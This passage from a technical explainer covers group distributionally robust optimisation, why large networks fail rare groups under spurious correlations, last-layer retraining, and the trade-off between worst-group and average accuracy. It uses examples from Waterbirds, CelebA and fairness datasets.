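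A small example has one parameter θ between 0 and 1 and two groups with losses

L₁ = θ² and L₂ = 4(1 − θ)².

The worst-group loss is lowest where the two are equal, at θ = 2/3, and its value there is 0.44. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same answer, because the derivative of the weighted loss,

(2/3) · 2θ − (1/3) · 8(1 − θ),

is zero at θ = 2/3. Equal weights give θ = 0.8 instead, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Balancing the groups is therefore not generally the right choice, even in a convex problem with two groups.

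The matching weights can also allow worse solutions. If two groups have losses θ and 1 − θ, the matching weights are one half each, and the weighted loss is 0.5 for every θ. Group DRO would pick θ = 0.5, but weighted training could stop at any θ between 0 and 1.

When the losses aren't convex, matching weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, z₁ and z₂. A simplified version has three candidate models.

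| Model | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model B has the lowest worst-case loss. If z₁ has weight w and z₂ has weight 1 − w, the weighted losses of A, B and C are 1 − w, 0.6 and w. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so A or C always has a lower weighted loss than B, and no fixed weights lead to the robust model. This couldn't happen with convex losses, because a model halfway between A and C would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, which is lower than B's.

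Neural networks have non-convex losses, so good fixed group weights may not exist for them. The counterexample doesn't show how often this happens in real networks, and the results of reweighting on Waterbirds and CelebA suggest that simple weights can come close. The counterexample also doesn't show that group DRO's algorithm would find model B, since the convergence theorem assumes convexity too.

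Even in the convex case, the proof doesn't give the weights in advance. They depend on the solution θ*, so finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. The usual choice, weighting each group by the inverse of its size, is a rule of thumb.

### Group DRO in language-model training

Developers of large language models face a similar choice of weights, because they train on data from many sources. Here a group is usually a source of data, and there may be no spurious attribute. Cao and colleagues note that other teams have improved language models by changing the weights of these groups during training. Cao and colleagues report promising results on pretraining benchmarks with their own update method, which extrapolates from earlier updates.

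*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. An adversary controls the difficulty of the prompts and how computation is divided among them.

Training on the worst group can add more overhead in large training systems than the 5% that Sagawa and colleagues measured. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that methods for adapting the data mixture can add substantial overhead or be hard to fit into these systems, which depend on speed, memory efficiency and standard software libraries. It therefore studies algorithms that use only the losses in the current minibatch. It also argues that a fixed standard of comparison doesn't account for how the worst data source changes as the model learns.

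Based on experiments in fine-tuning language models to produce structured output, *STaR-DRO* (2026) recommends starting with ordinary fine-tuning and turning on the robust weights only from the second epoch or later. Before then, a group's loss can be high simply because the model has learned little. The paper also treats weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, as part of the method. In its experiments, useful values ranged from roughly 0.05 to 0.15, and stronger decay was often better when there were more groups or fewer examples per group.

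## Why does a network that fits all its training data still fail the smallest group?

A network trained with group DRO under the usual settings fitted every Waterbirds training image but still misclassified 23% of the test images in its worst group. It classified new images of landbirds in forests well, but was much less accurate on new images of waterbirds in forests. Researchers have offered two explanations.

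Some researchers argue that large networks memorise the rare training examples instead of learning a rule that covers them. Others have found that the networks learn the right features but give them too little weight in the last layer.

### Wider networks do worse on rare groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size and trained every model with reweighting.

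The CelebA experiments used a 10-layer ResNet with widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, turned the output into m random features, and trained only a linear classifier on these features, with m ranging from 1 to 10,000.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
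| CelebA | Wide enough to fit all training images | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit all training images | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models had lower average test error on both datasets. With reweighting, worst-group error was low in small models, but it was the only error that rose with size. Under ERM, worst-group error was high at every size. In the large models, the worst group was always the smallest one: blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

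The result is puzzling because a large model can do everything a small one can. It could learn the same general pattern and memorise only the examples the small model gets wrong. It would then have zero training error and a low worst-group error, but training doesn't produce this solution.

### Counting the exceptions

To find out when this happens, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 training points with a label *y* and an attribute *a*, each either +1 or −1. The label and attribute agree in 90% of the points. Every point has 100 core features, each equal to *y* plus Gaussian noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to *a* plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

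A single core feature is almost useless because its noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging all 100 core features reduces the standard deviation to 1, but the sign of the average still gives the wrong label for about 16% of points. The average of the spurious features has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so it almost always identifies a. A model that has to fit every training point must memorise the points its rule gets wrong. The table gives the number of these points for each of the two rules.

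| Training data | Exceptions to the core rule | Exceptions to the spurious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 points, 90% majority | about 476 | 300 |
| 3,000 points, 50% majority | about 476 | 1,500 |
| 600 points, after subsampling the first row | about 95 | 300 |

With a 90% majority, a model that uses the spurious rule has fewer points to memorise. The count is rough because a model can mix the two rules, but it is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' hypothesis that training favours solutions that need little memorisation.

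The experiments also fit this explanation. When the majority groups made up 90% of the training data, a model too small to fit all the data had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one.

Making a model larger increases worst-group error only when the majority is large and the spurious features are informative enough relative to the core features. Sagawa and colleagues tested the second condition by making the spurious features noisier and leaving the core features unchanged. Small models had lower worst-group error than large ones only as long as the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features. With pure noise in place of the spurious features, a large model again had the lowest worst-group error.

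### Why memorising fewer points takes smaller weights

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. In their setting, each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features that are unrelated to the label. If N is much larger than the number of training points, the noise vectors of any two points are nearly perpendicular. The classifier can then memorise a training point by adding a multiple of that point's noise vector to its weights, which changes the output on that point and hardly affects the output on any other.

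When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) gradually turns its weights towards the max-margin classifier. That is the classifier with the shortest weight vector w that satisfies

y · (w · x) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Memorising a point makes w longer. Let s be the squared length of a point's noise vector. To raise the output on that point by c, the weights need c/s times its noise vector, which adds

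(c/s)² · s = c²/s

to the squared length of w.

Suppose the spurious feature equals a exactly and has a weight of 1. Every majority point then meets the condition with a margin of 1. Each minority point has a margin of −1 and needs a correction of 2, which costs 4/s. With n_min minority points, the squared length is

1 + 4 · n_min / s.

The core feature is noisy, so a classifier that uses it instead puts a fixed fraction of all n points on the wrong side, however large the weight on that feature. It has to memorise those points to fit the training data, which makes the squared length of its weight vector at least a constant times n/s. If n_min is much smaller than n, the vector that uses the spurious feature and memorises the minority is shorter. A new minority point has a new noise vector, so the memorised corrections don't apply to it, and the spurious feature gives it the wrong label.

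The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features. With at least 2,000 majority points per minority point and suitable noise levels, the worst-group error is at least two-thirds once N is large enough. Without noise features, a reweighted classifier can have a worst-group error below one-quarter at the same imbalance. The theorem shows that the effect can occur, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect on Waterbirds, which has only 19 majority images per minority image.

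### Why discarding data works where reweighting fails

The max-margin classifier is the same with and without group weights. On a point with a large margin m, the logistic loss is about e^(−m). Giving the point a weight of k changes this to

k · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln k)),

which has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln k. Balancing the Waterbirds groups means weighting a waterbird on land about 62 times as heavily as a landbird on land, and ln 62 is about 4.1. As training continues, the margins grow without limit, so a fixed difference of 4.1 matters less and less.

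Subsampling changes which points the model has to fit. In the last row of the table of exceptions, the core rule now leaves fewer exceptions to fit than the spurious one. Balancing the groups by subsampling leaves 5,548 of 162,770 images in CelebA, or 3.4%, and 224 of 4,795 in Waterbirds. On the remaining CelebA images, a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model, a small one trained on all the data, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. With subsampling, increasing the width lowered both errors.

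Newer experiments show a similar difference in larger pretrained networks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) balanced the groups for ResNet-50 and BERT by subsampling, sampling smaller groups more often, or weighting the loss. With the last two methods, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Weighting the loss also caused a collapse on MultiNLI, while subsampling caused none.

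Standard learning theory has trouble explaining why discarding data would help. Its usual bounds cover the worst of the classifiers that fit the training set, and more classifiers fit a smaller set. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) instead studies where the max-margin boundary lies. That boundary depends only on the most extreme points of each class, which tend to lie farther out in a larger sample.

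For example, suppose a single measurement separates 10,000 landbirds, centred at −4, from 100 waterbirds, centred at +4. Both have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary lies halfway between the highest landbird and the lowest waterbird. The highest of 10,000 Gaussian values is typically 3.85 above the mean, and the lowest of 100 is typically 2.51 below it. The boundary is therefore at about

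(−0.15 + 1.49) / 2 = 0.67,

which is too close to the waterbirds. A new waterbird falls on the wrong side about 14 times as often as it would with a boundary at zero. Discarding all but 100 landbirds moves the boundary back to zero on average.

If the noise were uniform, with a fixed maximum, both samples would reach almost to the edge of their range, so discarding landbirds would make no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar theorems for balanced classes with unequal groups, where the boundary tilts instead of shifting. They call the condition "heavy tails", but in their theorems they compare Gaussian-like tails, which statisticians call light, with bounded distributions.

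The theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In the one-dimensional case, the classes must be far enough apart to be separable, so all the error rates are tiny. In the example, waterbird error rises from 0.003% to 0.04%, far below the 40% seen on the Waterbirds dataset.

### The network has learned the bird

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether a network with poor worst-group accuracy has failed to learn to recognise the bird, as the memorisation argument might suggest. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

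| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without a misleading background, the standard model recognised birds almost as well as the model trained on images without backgrounds. Even the model trained without minority images reached 94.0%. It still did worst on the normal test images despite having no minority examples to memorise, so memorisation isn't necessary for the failure. When the training data does include minority examples, memorising them removes the training errors that would otherwise reduce the model's reliance on the background.

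If the features are good, it should be enough to change how the last layer combines them. This is the idea behind Kirichenko and colleagues' deep feature reweighting (DFR), which has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest, so that the network turns each image into a fixed list of features.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset from the validation set, keeping every example of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
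4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets the weights of many irrelevant features to zero.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights. They tune only the strength of the penalty, choosing it on one half of the validation set and then refitting on the whole set.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, DFR |
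|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (16 overlapping groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR's scores are within two points of the published group DRO results, which is too close to show that either method is better. On MultiNLI, DFR is three points behind. DFR achieved its gains without changing the features.

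The networks in the table were pretrained, so they may already have had useful features when training began. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits. The digits were grouped into five classes of two, and each class had a usual colour.

| Share of training digits in the usual colour | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
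| Worst-group accuracy, ERM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-group accuracy, DFR | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

An ERM network trained without the correlation reached 94.5% accuracy. So the network trained at a correlation of 95% had learned the digits' shapes nearly as well as it could, even though its own predictions were wrong for most examples in the worst group.

Good results from a new last layer are weaker evidence when the correlation is perfect, because features learned for one task can be useful for another. In a related experiment, the top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9. Logistic regression on the features of a network trained only on the top halves could still tell 7 from 9 with 92.5% accuracy. Networks trained on the full images did better than baselines of this kind when the correlation was 95% or 99%. At 100%,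 they did clearly better only in the version with two digits.

A follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), used DFR to measure the quality of features from different training methods. ERM features were highly competitive with those from group DRO. Good features didn't require strong regularisation, but their quality depended heavily on the choice of pretraining.

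### Do the two explanations conflict?

The finding about regularisation is compatible with the previous section, where group DRO needed a strong penalty or an early stop to do well. Group DRO trains the last layer and the features together, on images that the network can memorise without regularisation, whereas DFR fits its last layer to images that the network has never seen, so the network has had no chance to memorise their features. That is probably also why Kirichenko and colleagues got much worse results when they retrained the last layer on training images.

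In their Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the output of a frozen network. Their result therefore concerns how a classifier weights existing features, which is also what DFR changes. Both explanations can be right about the last layer. The frozen network's output contains the bird features, but on skewed data the smallest weights that fit every training example rely on the background and fit the minority examples as exceptions.

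If so, retraining the last layer on new examples shouldn't help when they are as skewed as the training set. Hill and colleagues tested this after earlier work had reported gains from retraining on imbalanced data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the training set and in the held-out set used for retraining. Retraining generally improved on ERM only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was also close to that of a whole network trained with ERM at the held-out set's ratio. The correlation between these two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but weaker on the other two datasets.

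Whitening gives more direct evidence that the preference for small weights is part of the problem. A feature whose values are five times as large needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same influence, and it adds only 1/25 as much to the squared length of the weight vector. Holstege and colleagues write the squared length as

Σ_k v_k² / λ_k,

where λ_k is the variance of the features along direction k and v_k is the classifier's reliance on that direction, measured in standard deviations. Directions with high variance are cheap to use. If the background varies more strongly than the bird in the network's features, the classifier will favour the background. Whitening rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and every direction has a variance of 1, which removes this advantage.

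In one artificial example, the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of cases. If the data are whitened and there are many examples and even more noise features, the weights of a max-margin classifier approach a limit that can be derived mathematically. In that limit, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the output and the spurious feature about 0.02.

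They then fitted new last layers to the training features of an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50. Whitening those features before the fit raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, with the same images and network and no group labels used in the fit. It also rose significantly on CelebA. On MultiNLI the difference wasn't significant, perhaps because negation words don't correspond to a high-variance direction. Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets.

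The max-margin theory only approximates what happens in practice, because it describes where training would eventually end, whereas real training stops much earlier. Hill and colleagues found that the weights of retrained last layers were still far from the max-margin solution on the same features after ten times the usual number of training steps. In theory, the distance can shrink as slowly as ln(ln t) / ln t, where t is the number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

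### When a new last layer is not enough

DFR can only reweight features that the network has already learned. On the two-part images that put a digit above a photograph of a car or truck, the network learned little about the vehicle when the digit predicted the label perfectly, and retraining the last layer couldn't make up for that.

Retraining only the last layer also had a limited effect on whether an ImageNet network classified by shape or by texture. On images where the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

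*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. It reports that retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Holstege and colleagues also cite *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) as evidence that the last layer is sometimes not enough.

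Retraining only the last layer can still raise worst-group accuracy substantially on the usual benchmarks. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) freeze an ERM network and adjust the stored features of a small set of training images, so that a last layer trained on them does better on the hardest validation images. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.6% to 93.1% with a ResNet-50, and from 82.7% to 92.6% with a newer convolutional network. With frozen features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, it reached only 80.5%, up from 68.4%.

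Yazdan Parast and colleagues note that their method depends on informative features. In their tests on recognising all 200 bird species, DFR also depended on them, reaching 72.9% accuracy with features from a network fine-tuned on the birds but 48.3% with features from ImageNet pretraining alone.

Nobody has yet explained in general why ERM learns the core feature at all when the spurious one already fits most of the data. Hill and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how a more balanced held-out set changes the weights on core and spurious features.

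## How much average accuracy does robustness cost?

The methods described so far raise worst-group accuracy, but they often lower average accuracy. In the main Waterbirds comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 27.7 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on how common the worst group will be when the model is used.

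### Why papers report both numbers

As shown earlier, average accuracy on any mixture of the groups is at least as high as worst-group accuracy, but worst-group accuracy doesn't determine how much higher it is. If the worst group makes up 1.2% of the data, a model with 90% accuracy on that group can have an average anywhere from 90% to 99.9%.

Average accuracy shows whether training improved the worst group by making the others worse. A network can improve on waterbirds on land by recognising birds better, or by labelling every uncertain bird on land a waterbird. The second method misclassifies more landbirds on land. These new errors don't affect worst-group accuracy until landbirds on land become the worst group, but they lower the average immediately because that group makes up 73% of the training mixture.

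### Why some cost is expected

As long as the correlation holds, the background helps predict the label. Suppose a blurred bird photographed in a forest would, judged without its background, be three times as likely to be a waterbird as a landbird. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land, so a land background is 19 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird. With the background included, the odds of a waterbird become 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%.

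A classifier that ignores the background would predict "waterbird" here and be right 14% of the time. If the background were unrelated to the type of bird, the same prediction would be right 75% of the time.

The background hardly matters when the photograph is clear. If the bird alone gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "waterbird", a forest background reduces them to 53 to 1, and "waterbird" is still the best prediction. The unavoidable loss of average accuracy therefore comes from ambiguous images, and it should shrink as networks get better at recognising the core feature.

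### A trade-off theorem for regression

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a version of this trade-off for linear models that predict a number. Each input has a core part u and a spurious part v, each consisting of d numbers. The label y is a linear function of u plus noise of variance σ², so v affects y only through its correlation with u. The model is fitted to n examples by minimising

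(1/n) · Σᵢ (θ · zᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where z is u and v together.

To measure reliance on the spurious part v, they replace the core part u with that of an unrelated example, as if pasting a truck onto a boat's background. The reliance C is the covariance between the model's output on this altered input and the original label. C is zero if the model ignores v.

With no penalty and more examples than input dimensions, C is zero on average over the label noise. As λ rises from zero, the test loss on data like the training data first falls and later rises. C rises at first and is still rising at the value of λ with the lowest test loss. Reducing λ from that value would make the model rely less on the cue but predict less accurately while the correlation holds.

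A small example shows why a penalty has this effect. Suppose a model uses one core number and one cue, each with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the fitted weights are 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between two correlated features keeps the squared weights small. When data are limited, smaller weights also make the model less sensitive to noise in the labels, so some penalty lowers the test loss.

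The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, uncorrelated core features with variance 1, and n > 2d. It describes the values that the loss and C approach when d and n are large. It also needs enough data to satisfy

2d/n ≤ (e_min/4) · min(1, (2e_max/σ²) / (e_max/e_min + 1)²),

where e_min and e_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. If each core number has a correlation of 0.5 with one cue, and σ² = 1, this requires about 43 examples per input number. At a correlation of 0.9 it requires about 4,200. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Bombari and Mondelli saw the same pattern in experiments with coloured digits.

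They also proved that a very wide network with a fixed, random hidden layer behaves like the linear model with a positive penalty, even when the network is trained with λ = 0. Large models can therefore rely on a cue even without an explicit penalty.

The theorem concerns squared loss and a covariance, so it can't be used to predict how many points of average accuracy a classifier will lose. It also covers only changes in λ. Another training method might reduce reliance on the cue with a smaller loss of average accuracy.

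### The cost in 2019

The next table gives the average accuracies from the comparison of ERM, reweighting and group DRO whose worst-group results appeared earlier.

| Dataset | ERM average | Reweighting average | Group DRO average | Group DRO's loss in average | Group DRO's gain on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 3.5 points | 27.7 points |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 2.0 | 41.1 |
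| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 1.4 | 11.3 |

The published standard deviations of these averages are between 0.1 and 0.3 points, so the losses are too large to be sampling error.

On Waterbirds, most of the drop in average accuracy came with the last few points gained in worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also published both accuracies for several fixed settings.

| Waterbirds model | Average | Worst group |
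|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and group-size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

Group DRO with a strong penalty gained 24.6 points on the worst group and lost only 0.7 points of average accuracy. Adding the adjustment gained another 5.9 points on the worst group and lost another 2.9 points of average accuracy.

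Part of this loss may come from the mislabelled species in Waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO's average accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7%, and its worst-group accuracy rose too. A method that gives waterbirds on land a large weight pushes the network to learn the few wrong labels in that group, which could make it misclassify ordinary landbirds in forests. Jo and colleagues don't report ERM's average accuracy on the corrected labels, so we don't know how much of the loss remains.

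### Similar robustness at different prices

In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, the loss in average accuracy also depended on the method. On the original Waterbirds labels, last-layer retraining and group DRO had almost the same worst-group accuracy, but their average accuracies differed by more than four points.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
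|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 62.6% | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 97.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 80.7% |
| Group DRO | 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 89.3% |

The 0.4-point difference between the two methods' worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds amounts to about three test images. Retraining the last layer was therefore nearly as robust as group DRO and lost 0.3 points of average accuracy, so group DRO's larger loss wasn't necessary for that robustness. On CelebA, however, group DRO had higher average and worst-group accuracy, so neither method generally loses less average accuracy.

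A newer method, *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), also caused a large drop in average accuracy on CelebA. It generates extra training images for under-represented clusters, then retrains the last layer on a balanced synthetic set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.6% to 85.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%.

On two other datasets, both numbers rose. The average went from 90.8% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.4% to 82.3% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. These results are weak evidence that robustness doesn't lower average accuracy. In MetaShift, the training cats appear with sofas and beds and the dogs with benches and bikes, but every test animal is on a shelf, so relying on those objects can't help at test time. For Waterbirds, an ERM average of 90.8% is well below the usual 97%, which suggests that Luo and colleagues didn't reweight the groups by their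 training shares. Without that reweighting, a model that relies less on the background should have a higher average, because the test set is evenly split between backgrounds.

### When does the robust model win on average?

The 2019 Waterbirds figures are enough to estimate how common the worst group must be before group DRO has the higher average. Assume that waterbirds on land are the worst group for both models, and that the other three groups keep their proportions relative to one another. Waterbirds on land make up p = 56/4,795, or 1.17%, of the training mixture. A model's accuracy on everything else is

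(average − p × worst-group accuracy) / (1 − p),

which is 97.4% for ERM and 93.5% for group DRO. Group DRO is therefore 27.7 points better on waterbirds on land and 3.87 points worse on the rest. If waterbirds on land make up a share s of the images in use, the two averages are equal when

27.7 × s = 3.87 × (1 − s),

which gives s = 12.3%. Both models then average about 93.3%. Below that share ERM has the higher average, and above it group DRO does. Sampling error in the published accuracies puts the break-even share between roughly 10% and 15%.

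A share of 12.3% is more than ten times the training share. In that mixture, about 39% of all waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in training. If the proportions stay close to those in the training data, a developer would get higher average accuracy from ERM.

Group DRO matches ERM's average accuracy after a smaller shift if landbirds also move onto water, where ERM is weak too. On the evenly split test set, the ERM model from the slides averages 86.7%, while group DRO averages at least 91.4%, its worst-group accuracy.

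By the same calculation, reweighting has higher average accuracy than ERM once waterbirds on land exceed about 8% of images, and group DRO overtakes reweighting only at about 33%. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on a 3.4-point difference in worst-group accuracy that is barely significant. Still, for moderate shifts in this group's share, reweighting has the best average accuracy of the three methods and is simpler than group DRO.

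On CelebA, group DRO has higher average accuracy than ERM once blond men make up about 5% of the images, compared with 0.9% in training. This threshold is lower than on Waterbirds because group DRO gains more accuracy on the worst group and loses less on the others.

All these thresholds assume that every error is equally serious. If missing a waterbird on land were ten times as serious as any other mistake, group DRO would be the better choice once waterbirds on land made up about 1.4% of images, which is close to their share of the training set.

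### The levelling-down objection

When groups consist of people, raising worst-group accuracy can harm people in other groups. With groups in the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, switching from ERM to group DRO corrects about 32 errors on waterbirds on land and adds about 380 errors in the other groups for every 10,000 images. A medical model with the same figures would harm roughly twelve patients for each one it helped.

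Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise a more extreme form of this, in which a change makes better-off groups worse off without helping anyone else. Philosophers call this levelling down. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first relabel some Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. This makes the two groups' detection rates equal, but more white patients have undetected cancer and no Black patient is better off.

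Mittelstadt and colleagues direct this objection at fairness measures that require equal results. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reward lowering a better-off group's accuracy, since that can't raise the minimum. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a model that minimises the highest group error does at least as well on every group as a model with equal error rates, and may do better on some. This is because its highest group error is at most the rate that all groups share under the equal-error model.

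Their experiments include COMPAS, a dataset of arrest records used to predict reoffending, with groups defined by race and by sex. On the training data, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. A method that equalised the errors raised every group's error to between 38% and 39%, so even the group with the highest error under the minimax model did worse.

The argument also applies to the groups in this setting. According to the fairness toolkit paper *OxonFair* (2024), existing minimax fairness methods define a group for each combination of demographic group and label.

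This reply addresses the objection that the harm is pointless, but not the objection that the benefit may be too small. Under a strict maximin rule, only the worst-off group matters, so any loss to the others is acceptable if they stay above the minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast strict equality with several other views, including prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off but still counts everyone else. On the Waterbirds figures at training proportions, a prioritarian would prefer group DRO only if they counted an error in the worst group as at least about twelve times as bad as an error elsewhere.

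Minimising the highest error can also leave several models tied. A model with group errors of 10%, 9% and 8% ties with one whose errors are 10%, 3% and 2%, although the second is much better for two of the groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) resolves these ties by minimising the second-highest error among the tied models, and then the third-highest.

Diana and colleagues propose a different rule that also limits the loss of average accuracy. It minimises the average error subject to a cap γ on every group's error. Raising γ slightly can sometimes lower the average error a lot. They demonstrate this on COMPAS with a cap on false positives, the people wrongly predicted to reoffend. Reducing every group's false-positive rate to zero raised the overall error to 44%, but allowing a rate of up to 5% lowered it to 39%.

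Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a similar rule, which they call levelling up. It sets a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as the share of cancers detected, and requires the model to meet it. Among the four fixed settings on Waterbirds, a minimum accuracy of 80% in every group would select group DRO without the adjustment, which has an average accuracy of 96.6%. A minimum of 90% would select the adjusted model, which averages 93.7%.

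## Are group labels needed for training, or only for choosing the model?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, or 162,770 labels on CelebA. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer method described earlier, needs them only for the 19,867 validation images. Papers usually sort methods into three levels by how much group information they use.

| Group labels available | Use of the labels | Examples |
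|---|---|---|
| Training and validation sets | Weighting examples in training, and choosing the model | Group DRO, group reweighting, group subsampling |
| Validation set only | Choosing the model, and in some methods a final training step | Just Train Twice, DFR |
| Neither | None | ERM tuned for average accuracy |

### Seven methods with the same tuning budget

Idrissi and colleagues tested how much each level of access to group labels helps. They compared ERM, group DRO, Just Train Twice and four ways of balancing the data. Two of these balance the groups, by subsampling or reweighting, and two balance the classes in the same ways, which requires no attribute labels. Each method got 50 random hyperparameter settings on each of four datasets, with five runs per setting, for a total of 7,000 runs. For every method, they kept the setting and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on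 the validation set, so even ERM used group labels for model selection.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column shows how far the mean fell when they chose models by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Training group labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Loss without validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 15.6 points |
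| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 19.7 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 13.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 14.9 |

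Group labels in the training data made a fairly small difference. Reweighting by group instead of by class raised the mean by 2.2 points, and even the gap between ERM and group DRO was only 7 points. Without group labels in the validation data, every method lost more than 10 points. Group DRO chosen by average accuracy had a mean of 65.6%, well below the 73.5% for ERM chosen by worst-group accuracy.

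This comparison probably overstates the case a little. Someone with group labels for the training set can hold out some of those examples for validation, so few people would need to tune group DRO by average accuracy. Average accuracy is also only the simplest criterion that doesn't require group labels, and newer methods use others.

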